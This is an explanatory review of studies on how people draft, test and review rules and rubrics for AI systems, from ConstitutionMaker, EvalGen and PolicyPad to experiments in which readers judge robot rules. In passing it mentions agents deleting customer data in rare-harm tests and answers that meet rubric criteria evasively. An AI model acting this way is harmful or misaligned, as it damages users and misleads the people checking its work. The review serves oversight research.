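A better test is whether a drafted rubric ranks answers in the same order as an expert's. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer each task, scored the answers with both rubrics and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A single draft by GPT-5.1 averaged 0.359 across four benchmarks. The researchers then used software to pick the best of five drafts and add criteria for requirements and flaws that the rubric had overlooked. The software also removed criteria that an evasive answer could meet or that a weak model's answers met more often than a strong model's. Two rounds of this raised the correlation to 0.428, which is still only moderate agreement. Software can therefore do some of the correcting before a person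 sees the draft.

Problems with the expert criteria may explain part of the remaining gap. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the human-written answers in the medical benchmark did not score highly under its own rubrics. Two good experts might also weight the same answer differently. The researchers still advise having experts review every generated rubric, which they expect to be much quicker than writing one from scratch. How much experts' revisions improve a rubric would need to be tested separately.

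### What rule files contain and how they change

Benchmarks use rules that researchers selected or generated for the purpose. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the rules that developers keep in their own files. For *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, they collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with AI coding tools and surveyed 99 developers. The developers rated rules about a program's overall structure as highly important, but the files consisted mainly of rules about workflow and code formatting.

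The researchers also examined 1,540 changes to rules. Of the changes whose reason was clear from the records, 56% added new constraints or background information. In the survey, 78% of developers said they changed rules to correct the AI's mistakes, typically by adding a prohibition instead of editing an existing rule, which is much how the kettle rule came about.

Across 160 rule changes, the projects' average compliance with the rule in question rose from 49% to 72%, according to a model that judged the work before and after. This doesn't show that the rules were good, since a project can comply perfectly with a bad rule. The new wording also may not have caused the improvement, because a team that writes down a rule about folder names may be renaming its folders anyway.

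Cai and colleagues' sample mixes human-written rules with an unknown number drafted by AI. Of the 83 projects, 25 used Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, which generates three rule files by default. Cai and colleagues excluded the file that describes the product but kept the other two.

In a larger survey, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found instruction files in about a quarter of them. A third of those projects' instructions showed some trace of outside text or AI help, such as a generator's standard opening line or a label marking the original upload as AI-assisted. Zarzycki warns that such traces don't show whether a person or a model wrote the file as a whole. Developers later edited 82% of the instructions that had a generator's signature, about the same share as for the rest. Most generated drafts therefore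 get some attention eventually, but an edit may just as well be a new build command as a correction. Rules are also often hard to check later, because 74% of the instructions give no reason.

### Preferences and rare harm

Many rules have nothing to do with whether a task succeeds, so an agent can ignore them and still pass every test. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) studied 91 rule files at a large technology company. Besides rules about the code, they found instructions to stay within the request, to ask for help when stuck and to get a plan approved before carrying it out.

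*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be. The researchers asked agents to extend a program whose existing code all formatted its output one way, although the user wanted another. The agents produced working code in the user's preferred format in none of 60 trials without guidance, and in 59 with a written rule. A benchmark whose tests accept either format would show no benefit from the rule. Similarly, the share of returns that the shop's chatbot handles correctly doesn't show whether it should greet customers by their first name.

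Rules against rare harm are difficult to test. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data once in 1,000 tasks. A run of 138 tasks, the size of the new benchmark by Gloaguen and colleagues, would have only a 13% chance of including even one such deletion. A rule that prevented it would usually leave the score unchanged, and might look like a waste of money if it made the agent slower. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a human-written file on four agents and found that two clashing rules lowered one agent's score by a third, but harmful acts were too rare to judge the file by. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving agents tasks designed to provoke harm, which works only for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

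## Small studies of tools that draft principles and criteria

Several research teams have built tools that let people guide a model while it drafts rules or criteria, and have observed small groups using them. Unlike benchmarks of unreviewed drafts, these studies include the person who knows what a rule is supposed to achieve. Depending on the tool, this person praises or criticises an answer, rewrites it, or grades a batch of answers. The model turns that feedback into a rule or criterion, and the person decides whether to keep it.

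### Principles drafted from praise and criticism

ConstitutionMaker set the pattern for tools that draft principles in 2023. Before building it, Petridis and colleagues watched eight designers and engineers write principles for chatbots by hand. Most of the chatbots' answers were passable, so the participants found it hard to imagine better ones. When they disliked something, they struggled both to work out what bothered them and to turn that into an instruction.

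The tool tries to make it easier to turn feedback on a chatbot's answers into principles. The user describes a chatbot, then talks to it and compares three candidate answers at each turn. The user can praise an answer, criticise it or rewrite it. For praise and criticism, a model offers three possible reasons, and the user picks one or types another. The model then turns the reason into a principle, using the conversation so far to make it specific and to say when it applies. If the user rewrites an answer, the model first describes how the two versions differ, then drafts a principle from the difference. The principle goes straight into the chatbot's prompt, where the user can edit it. The user can also rewind the conversation to see whether the answers improve.

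Fourteen professionals at a large technology company tried the tool for 20 minutes and a simpler version for another 20. Half started with each version. The simpler version showed one answer at a time and left people to write the principles themselves. Participants worked with two chatbots, one that planned holidays and one that planned meals. The researchers encouraged them to write at least ten principles for each chatbot, but only ones they thought useful.

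| Measure | With ConstitutionMaker | Writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| "I can write rules that guide the bot effectively" (1–7) | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| "It is easy to turn my feedback into rules" (1–7) | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| "I can write rules quickly and efficiently" (1–7) | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| "I had to work hard mentally" (1–7) | 3.00 | 5.21 |
| Principles written per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |

(The statements are shortened.) All five differences were statistically significant, but the difference on another question, about how varied people's rules were, was not. Of the 14 people, 12 preferred the tool.

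These figures measure how people felt and how much they wrote. Nobody tested the principles for errors, for instance by running new conversations and having an outsider judge the answers. Participants thought the chatbot followed the tool's principles better, but a chatbot can follow a bad principle perfectly. The number of principles doesn't reliably measure quality either, because the kettle rule would count as much as a sound one.

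Of the 95 principles that people produced with the tool, 40 came from praise, and in 37 of those cases the user picked a ready-made reason. Another 28 came from criticism, but users picked a ready-made reason for only 8 of these, apparently because they knew what was wrong with the answer. The rest came from rewriting an answer or typing a principle directly. The model therefore supplied both the reason and the rule for 45 of the 95 principles.

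Ready-made reasons can help people explain what they mean, but may also lead them to say something different. One participant asked which of several pizzerias had the best thin crust and disliked the one-line answer without knowing why. From a list of ready-made reasons, the participant chose the complaint that the answer ignored the other pizzerias, and later called this "at least one of many potential reasons". The model turned the complaint into a rule for all questions that compare items on a list. The participant may have wanted that rule, but a sentence about the crust might have been enough.

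The model also turned praise into rules for things the chatbot was already doing well, and these rules could make the chatbot worse. One participant liked that the holiday chatbot asked several questions before suggesting a destination, and chose a reason for the praise that mentioned the budget. The model drafted "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." From then on, the chatbot asked only about the budget. It's hard to see what a reviewer reading that rule could object to.

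People who wrote principles by hand more often made them too vague, and vague principles often changed nothing. One example was "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", which was meant to make the chatbot ask about preferences and allergies before planning a meal. Principles also conflicted in both versions of the tool. One participant looking for dog-friendly hotels told the chatbot to give at least ten recommendations and later, wanting a decision, told it to give only one. The chatbot then switched back and forth between the two. Each rule made sense when it was written, so Petridis and colleagues suggested having a model compare every pair of principles and propose ways to resolve conflicts.

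### Anchoring on the first draft

People found a drafted principle a useful starting point even when it wasn't quite what they wanted. One participant said a draft might be only half right but was easier to build on.

The risk of starting from a draft is *anchoring*, where a first suggestion influences what a person later writes or decides. Someone who starts from "Be fair to customers whose items arrive damaged" may change a word or two and move on. If they had started from a blank page, they might have written about the case on their mind, which involved cracked kettles and a 90-day limit.

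Anchoring might help explain the overly specific principles in ConstitutionMaker's study. The tool's prompt was designed to produce specific principles with conditions, and the participant who ended up with the rule about budgets had only liked that the chatbot was gathering information. If people tend to keep the draft's level of detail, the developer who writes the drafting prompt has more influence over the final rules than the reviewer may realise.

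Anchoring is one possible explanation, but people may also have kept a draft because it matched what they wanted, or to avoid rewriting it. Petridis and colleagues give no figures for how much people changed the drafts. A better test would give one group a general draft of a rule and another a specific draft of the same rule, then compare the versions they approve. Asking people to write their own rule before seeing the draft would help show whether the draft had changed what they wanted.

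### Letting grades choose how to apply a criterion

A reviewer who approves a criterion may still be wrong about how the software will apply it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues addressed this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) with EvalGen, a tool for developers who want automatic checks on a model's answers. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit or a positive tone. The developer edits the list, deletes what seems unnecessary and adds what is missing. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a model that grades answers.

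While the candidate checks are running, the developer marks a sample of answers as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the check that best agrees with these grades. The developer therefore reviews each criterion's wording directly and its implementation indirectly, by judging answers. Other researchers have let people choose the rule itself by judging cases.

EvalGen's report card describes the chosen checks with two rates. *Coverage* is the share of bad answers that the checks flag, and the *false failure rate* (FFR) is the share of good answers that they flag. These correspond to the hit rate and the false alarm rate, with answers in place of rules and software in place of the reviewer. An answer counts as flagged if it fails at least one check. *Alignment*, which here only means agreement with the developer's grades, combines the two:

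$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1-\text{FFR})}{\text{coverage} + (1-\text{FFR})}$$

Alignment is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever either part is low. Checks that flag every answer have perfect coverage, but they also have an FFR of 1, which makes their alignment zero.

For one test, Shankar and colleagues had a model write 100 product descriptions and graded them all themselves, finding 49 bad and 51 good. The checks that EvalGen selected flagged about 36 of the bad descriptions and 20 of the good ones. That gives a coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39:

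$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times 0.73 \times 0.61}{0.73 + 0.61} \approx 0.66$$

Of the 56 descriptions that the checks flagged, more than a third were fine.

An earlier system that generates criteria without human input reached a coverage of only 0.49 at the same FFR, and it needed nine checks where EvalGen used four. This suggests that having a person edit the list helps, but the researchers did the editing themselves, and the two systems also select checks differently. On a second task, summarising conversations between doctors and patients, the two systems scored the same, and both missed two thirds of the bad summaries. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether rules become more accurate when ordinary users edit them.

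Under these definitions, a single failed check is enough to flag an answer, so adding a check can raise coverage and the FFR but can't lower either. A developer who adds a criterion for every new mistake will therefore tend to catch more bad answers but also reject more good ones.

### What nine developers did with EvalGen

Shankar and colleagues then used a Twitter post to recruit nine practitioners who had built software on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to build checks for a model that identified and described well-known people and other entities in 100 tweets. Six asked for suggested criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading answers. Participants typically removed some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. They usually left the suggested type of check unchanged, even in the rare cases where it made little sense, such as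 using a model to count words. They may have been anchored by the suggestion here too, or they may not have cared much about the setting.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. They were less happy with the finished checks. When asked whether the checks agreed with their grades, they gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

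One problem was that participants meant different things by the same criterion. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags in the output. One participant meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while another was happy to see Nike listed without the #. Both got the same code, which checked for the # character and so suited only the second participant. More grading wouldn't have helped the first, because grades are only used to choose among candidate pieces of code, and all the candidates were based on the same misreading.

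Perhaps the most worrying observation in the study is how participants reviewed the finished checks. EvalGen showed them a table with every answer and the result of every check. Eight people looked mainly at the answers that a check had flagged, to see whether it had been too harsh, so they could easily miss bad answers that had passed every check. Only one went through the table answer by answer, which is how someone would find those.

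### Criteria drift

The study's best-known finding is that people need criteria to grade answers, but grading answers also changes their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* and saw it in five of the nine participants.

Participants wanted to add criteria when they came across kinds of mistakes they hadn't thought of, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first marked an answer as bad if even one extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking some answers as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so this person's grades didn't always reflect their current view.

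Drift is a serious problem when a person reviews a rule only once, before it is used. Suppose the shop's manager approves the rule "Apologise when an item arrives damaged." After reading 50 replies that each apologise three times, the manager wants one apology and a quick refund. The rule matched exactly what the manager wanted when they approved it. Reading it more slowly wouldn't have helped, because the information that changed their mind was in the replies. A test with planted faults would not detect this change either, because it compares the manager's decisions with an answer key written in advance.

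One remedy is to show people answers before asking them to approve anything. Both participants who graded answers first found it very useful, and one who hadn't said that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But those who graded first still refined their criteria later. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would have stopped changing their criteria if they'd had more time, because they were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions about old standards. The sessions were short, so this is still a guess. Drift may well slow down once a reviewer has seen the common mistakes, and start again when the company switches to a model that makes different ones.

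It's also unclear whether drift improves the rules. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first standard was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept failing to meet it. The reason hardly matters for a rule about proper nouns, but a reviewer who relaxes a safety rule because the model often breaks it has made the rule worse.

### Later evidence on changing standards

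Some apparent drift may be ordinary inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI, but each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both rounds, without being told it would return. The two ratings of this idea agreed only moderately (reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect). The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. One person's rating would have had to change by more than 4.4 points to show with confidence that they had changed their mind.

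Even so, this kind of variation can mislead a developer. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI's selection of ideas to the first set of ratings. The newly selected ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the unchanged idea. Similarly, if the shop rewrote its rules to fit one afternoon of grading and the manager then liked the new replies better, some of the apparent improvement might come from the manager's mood.

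Over longer periods, standards do shift in one direction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote for either one, a tie or "both are bad". The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes, 17.1% on average, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters the researchers could follow over time, though they could identify those voters only by network address. New voters were stricter from their first vote.

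The choice between the two models was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes kept rising. Chen and colleagues think better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations. With EvalGen, by contrast, people changed their minds because of the particular answers in front of them, and at least two became more lenient.

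Approving a rule is an absolute judgment, the kind that drifted. Ranking drafts might give steadier results, but the best draft on a list can still be a bad rule. Keeping some old answers for comparison is more promising. In the Arena data, correcting each model's results for the monthly trend among other unchanged models removed most of the drift. The shop could save 30 replies and have the manager grade them again at every review. If grades have fallen for both the old and new replies, the manager has become stricter. If only the new replies do badly, the rules or the model probably need attention.

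Some tool designers now start from examples instead of a list of criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), the paper on a scoring tool called Attune, argues that tools which ask for criteria up front don't account for criteria drift. It proposes working out the criteria from scored examples, by finding what examples with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest. The resulting rules have to cover every case, even unusual ones, so they become more complex as the examples become more varied, which could make them harder to review.

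### Experts who draft and test together

Most developers lack the knowledge needed to write rules for a chatbot that talks to people in distress. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) spent 15 weeks with OpenAI observing nine mental health experts as they worked on such rules. The experts couldn't test what a rule would do because they had no model that followed their drafts. One said that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts also spent a lot of time on exact wording.

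PolicyPad is a shared document where a group writes rules for a model. Each member has a private panel of sample conversations that shows how the model responds under the current draft. Saving a new version of the rules regenerates the latest answer in every conversation. The group can also rewrite the model's answer in a shared conversation, and a second model then drafts a rule from the changes. This adapts ConstitutionMaker's rewriting feature for groups.

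In the main study, 22 experts in mental health or law worked in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler shared editor with a chatbot at the side. The groups accepted every rule that PolicyPad drafted from their edits. One expert said the suggestions were welcome even when they "weren't necessarily dead on", because they gave the group ideas for other rules. Accepting a suggestion therefore meant something like keeping it in the draft for now. That is reasonable in a brainstorming session, and Feng and colleagues regard the results as rough prototypes, but it would be dangerous for a company to treat this kind of acceptance as approval.

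The strongest result in PolicyPad's favour is that experts using it wrote more statements that added something to existing rules. This matters because missing rules are the fault that reviewers of a finished list are least able to notice. Feng and colleagues compared the experts' statements with published rules from OpenAI and Anthropic and with principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. They found something new in 40 of the statements written with PolicyPad (51.9%), but in only 10 of those written with the simpler editor (18.2%). One group of lawyers, for instance, wanted the model to answer questions about what a person *can* do and refer questions about what they *should* do to a lawyer. Others wanted it to find out which jurisdiction's law applies before giving a full answer.

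A new rule can be wrong. Experts from other groups rated the policies written with PolicyPad and with the simpler editor equally good, with a typical score of 4 out of 5 for both importance and agreement. Novelty was also hard to judge. After a model filtered the statements, the two researchers who made the final decisions agreed only moderately until they discussed their differences. PolicyPad also showed experts the sample conversations, whereas users of the simpler editor got only the opening messages, and only if they asked. Easy access to cases may account for much of the difference.

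The study also gives a reason to doubt that groups review more reliably than individuals. If three people each miss 70% of faulty rules and work independently, only about 34% of those rules will get past all three ($0.7^3$). But the experts rarely challenged one another, possibly out of politeness towards new colleagues. If two members go along with the first, the group still misses 70%. The experts did disagree about large questions, such as whether the model should ever act like a therapist, so agreement within groups wasn't always a sign that the answer was obvious.

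Testing was also limited, because the five conversations that each session started with were used both to inspire the rules and to test them. One lawyer was pleased that the model was now doing everything the group had discussed. This shows that the model followed the rules in those five conversations, but they may have left out the cases where the rules go wrong. PolicyPad lets people extend a conversation or write a new one, and a reviewer would have to do this to look for such cases.

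### How much a dozen people can show

A small study is good for finding problems that many users share. If a problem affects 30% of users, a study of nine typical users has a 96% chance of including at least one who runs into it. Watching people also reveals behaviour that a score would not show, such as the developers who looked only at flagged answers, or the experts who accepted a rule because it gave them another idea.

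A study of nine people gives only a rough idea of how common a problem is. Five of the nine EvalGen users showed criteria drift. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 27% and 81%. They weren't, because they had answered a post looking for people interested in who validates the validators.

These studies provide even less evidence about how many errors reviewers miss. Nobody planted faulty suggestions in the trials of ConstitutionMaker, EvalGen or PolicyPad, so there is no hit rate (the share of faulty suggestions that reviewers reject). Planting a few would have given only a rough estimate. If each of the nine developers had received one faulty criterion and six had rejected it, the hit rate would have been 67%, with a plausible range from 35% to 88%. Narrowing that range to about 10 points either side would take roughly 100 judgements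 of faulty rules, and more if the same few people made them all, because one person tends to miss the same kind of fault repeatedly.

PolicyPad's acceptance rate of 100% doesn't fill the gap, because nobody checked how many of the drafted rules were faulty.

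## Experiments on reading rules for errors

Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, asked people to judge rules already known to be sound or faulty. The rules governed a robot in a simple game, so whether they were faulty was a matter of fact. People wrote the rules, not an AI model, and they used a formal logic instead of plain English. But readers had much the same task as the shop manager, which was to read a short set of rules and decide whether anything could go wrong if the system followed them.

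### Will the robot always win?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding its opponents, who stand still. The rules use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must be true and when. Here is a simple made-up example for a game of 30 steps:

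$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,15]}(\text{robot at flag}) \ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{robot clear of opponents})$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point in this interval" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout this interval", so the robot must reach the flag at some point in the first 15 steps and stay clear of its opponents for the whole game. A robot that reaches the flag and then stays there follows this rule but doesn't win, though it's easy to read the rule and picture a robot that picks up the flag and carries it home.

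Participants chose between three answers. A set of rules was valid if every plan that followed it would win, and invalid if some plan that followed it could lose, as in the example, or if no plan could follow it. The example becomes valid if we add that the robot must be home at some point between steps 16 and 30, provided the flag is close enough to make this possible. If the flag is 20 steps away, no plan can follow the rule.

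Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had a map and some rules in one of three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second translated the symbols into English, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. The third was a decision tree. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, and the best performer earned another $25.

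On average, participants got 13.6 of their 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. As a group, they were no more accurate than someone who answered "valid" every time, who would have averaged 50% because half of the 60 cases were valid. The comparison is a little harsh, because participants who rejected a faulty set of rules for the wrong reason got no credit.

Neither the format nor the complexity of the rules made a significant difference. Participants tended to prefer the English version, but it didn't make them measurably more accurate. This suggests that the main difficulty was thinking through everything the rules allowed, rather than reading unfamiliar symbols. The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they amounted to no more than a paragraph of text, much less than a real system would need. Complexity might well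 matter over a wider range.

People who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, did better. But the correlation was weak (0.28), and only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with the field.

The result matters partly because researchers often recommend formal rules as readable. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that called temporal logic rules interpretable or made similar claims. Three cited social-science research to support the claim, but none used that research in its method. None of the 25 had tested whether anyone other than its authors could understand the rules. The claim is still common. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logic "compact and interpretable", although its method has users judge examples of behaviour because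 many users can't write the formulas.

### Affirmation bias

Participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong about rules that allowed the robot to lose. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this *affirmation bias*, a tendency to judge a rule valid, which raises accuracy on valid rules and lowers it on invalid ones. This bias is especially harmful for a company that relies on review, because it leads reviewers to approve the rules they most need to reject.

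Affirmation bias looks like a response bias towards approval, but Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may also have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader who does this will approve the made-up rule above, because a robot that follows it can win. The losing plan never occurs to this reader, so they have no suspicion to ignore.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If readers have suspicions but don't act on them, the shop can tell its manager to reject rules more readily. If readers stop at the first good case, that advice would mostly make them reject sound rules more often, and the shop would need to tell its manager to look for a bad case instead. The effect sizes don't show which explanation is right, because they can't be converted into a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

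An earlier study of people with training in logic gives some weak evidence of the bias. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers whether particular sequences of events followed a given formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case but one, which involved sequences that broke the formula. These readers did better overall than the participants in the robot experiment, but their task was much easier, because checking one sequence against a rule doesn't require thinking of the others that the rule allows.

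### Confidence and accuracy

In the robot experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. That difference is far too small for a company to make up for inaccurate readers by sending the rules they are unsure about to someone else.

The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though the group was too small to rule out a modest difference. The result is still a reason not to treat an expert's certainty as evidence that a rule is sound, even if the expert is somewhat more accurate than a novice.

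The follow-up experiment in 2024 found much the same, with no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in any of its three groups. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

### Making readers work through examples

In that follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers do better if they have to work out examples for themselves, which teachers call active learning. In this simpler game, the robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged whether ten sets of rules were valid.

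The control group only had to read the rules. A second group had to draw routes for the robot before answering. They needed three winning routes that followed the rules to call the rules valid, or one losing route that followed them to call them invalid. A third group did the same but got feedback from software, which rejected any route that broke the rules.

The control group judged 62% of the rules correctly, the group that drew routes 66%, and the group that also got feedback 67%. The differences were not significant (p = 0.453), but each group had at most 18 people, so a benefit of 10 points could easily have gone undetected. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but a reader who is wrong about a third of the time can't be the only safeguard. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between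 36 and 40.

Many participants had trouble following the rules, regardless of whether the robot would win. Without feedback, 34% of the routes they drew broke the rules. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 routes.

The exercise may also have asked for the wrong examples. Three winning routes don't rule out a losing one, so a participant could meet the requirement and still approve a faulty set of rules. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules than people who rightly rejected them. The shop's manager could make the same mistake by checking the kettle rule against three customers whose appliances arrived cracked last week, since all three would get the right answer.

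A better method, used by one participant, was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and check whether the rules would stop it. The manager could similarly imagine a customer who wants a refund for something they broke themselves. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for loopholes for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, are better at this than experts in logic.

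Affirmation bias did not reappear. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid sets of rules. The bias may depend on the task, or this smaller experiment may have missed it.

### Why 65% isn't an improvement on 45%

The two tests were too different to show whether people got better at reading rules from one experiment to the next.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
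|---|---|---|
| Task for the robot | Fetch a flag and bring it home | Reach a target within 30 steps |
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols in each set of rules | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Format | Formula, English text or decision tree | Formula with words such as ALWAYS in place of symbols |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Most of the apparent gain between the two experiments comes from the difference in the number of possible answers. Participants scored 12 points above random guessing in the first experiment and 15 points above it in the second, a gain of only 3 points.

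Hurley and colleagues also excluded 8 of their 51 participants for giving up, for instance by spending less than a minute per question in the control group. That makes sense when testing a teaching method. But a manager who gives up on a long list of rules may well approve the rest, and a company can't leave those approvals out of its results.

### From formal rules to ordinary ones

There are two reasons to expect better results with ordinary rules, such as those a shop manager reviews for a chatbot. The manager doesn't have to work out a robot's position on a grid, and knows the shop and its customers, while the participants were new to the game.

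However, the basic difficulty is the same. A reader has to find a case that follows the rule and still turns out badly, such as the dropped toaster for the kettle rule. The English version of the robot rules didn't help people find such cases. Knowing the subject can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists read formal rules that referred to real-world things and fell back on everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic. Similarly, a manager who knows that the shop has a 90-day limit may read it into a rule that doesn't mention it.

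In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic did well at a simpler reading task, interpreting short temporal logic queries about an AI agent's behaviour, though some struggled with constraints. After understanding a statement, however, a reviewer still has to work out what would happen if a system acted on it.

Rules in ordinary language can also have several meanings, as "arrived damaged" did for the shop. Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate "Blue will turn on", a sentence about a coloured light, into logic. The researchers meant that the light would be on now or later, but some participants reasonably took the sentence to mean that the light was off and would switch on. With a formal rule, at most one of these readings is right.

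Translating between English and formal logic also causes errors, even among people who have studied logic. In the three later rounds of the study by Greenman and colleagues, participants got 15% to 24% of translations from logic into English wrong, and 28% to 47% of those from English into logic. The word "until" often caused mistakes. In this logic, "x until y" guarantees that y will eventually happen, which half of the students in one round missed. In everyday English, "keep the ticket open until the customer replies" doesn't imply that the customer will ever reply. A plain-English version of a formal rule can therefore look right to a reviewer but differ from the rule the software follows.

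This affects services that turn a company's policy into formal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which uses language models to write the formulas, treats checking by non-experts as a central challenge. It proposes, among other things, that the model explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the original text. That could help, but a model that misinterpreted the requirement might also write a convincing explanation of the wrong formula.

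### Faults in plain-language plans and requirements

Few experiments plant known faults in ordinary-language rules and count how many people find them. None seems to have been published on rules that a language model drafted for an AI system. The nearest evidence comes from work on plans for AI agents and on software requirements.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had drafted a plan in plain English for each task. Three plans were sound and three were faulty by the researchers' standard. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The cleanest comparison comes from the two groups, out of four, that saw the plans as the model wrote them.

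| Task | Plan | Distrusted by first group (63 people) | Distrusted by second group (64 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Faulty | 11% | 20% |
| Pay off a credit card | Faulty | 21% | 11% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 10% | 3% |
| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 6% | 3% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 13% | 16% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 19% |

On average, people distrusted about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the sound ones. If we count distrust as rejection, the hit rate equals the false alarm rate and $d'$ is zero, the same as for the manager who approves rules at random.

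This result rests on only six plans, and the faulty ones all concerned tasks that people considered risky. Some of the faults were also minor. With the faulty credit card plan, the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time when it worked alone. The currency plan had a clearer fault, because it put two exchanges into one step when the assistant could take only one action per step. The assistant failed every time in both groups. The tutorial had explained this format, yet at least 80% of people trusted the plan. A plan covers a single task, though, and people might read a permanent rule more carefully.

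Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with planted faults in software requirements, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*. Each of 34 computer engineering students inspected about 40 plain-language requirements for a video game with ChatGPT's help, and a similar number for another game without it. About half of the requirements had a known problem of one of nine types. Some of these problems were contradictions or conflicting numbers, but others were matters of style, such as weak verbs, that don't always cause trouble.

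The students did about 8% worse with ChatGPT on a measure that combines how many problems they found with how many of their reports were correct. They also saved no time. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped, so the size of the effect is unclear. Broccia and colleagues suspect that students relied on ChatGPT instead of reading closely. If so, a manager who asks a second model to help check the first model's rules might read them less carefully.

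The study also reports that students who started with ChatGPT improved less from the first session to the second. That finding is less reliable because, with two groups and two sessions, it's hard to separate a lasting effect of ChatGPT from its effect during the session. Everyone also inspected the same game first, so the second set of requirements may have been easier.

Other recent studies of requirements offer less direct evidence. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) found that adding diagrams to the text didn't generally make inspection more accurate, which fits the lack of a format effect in the robot experiment. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed software specifications that a model had written from food-safety law, and 64 of their 105 comments pointed out possible problems. People do raise objections when asked to assess a text on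 specific criteria, but without a list of the actual faults, we can't tell how many they missed. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people rated a model's rewrites of their own requirements above the originals, including on how well they matched what the person wanted, but these ratings don't show whether people would have noticed a mistake in a rewrite.

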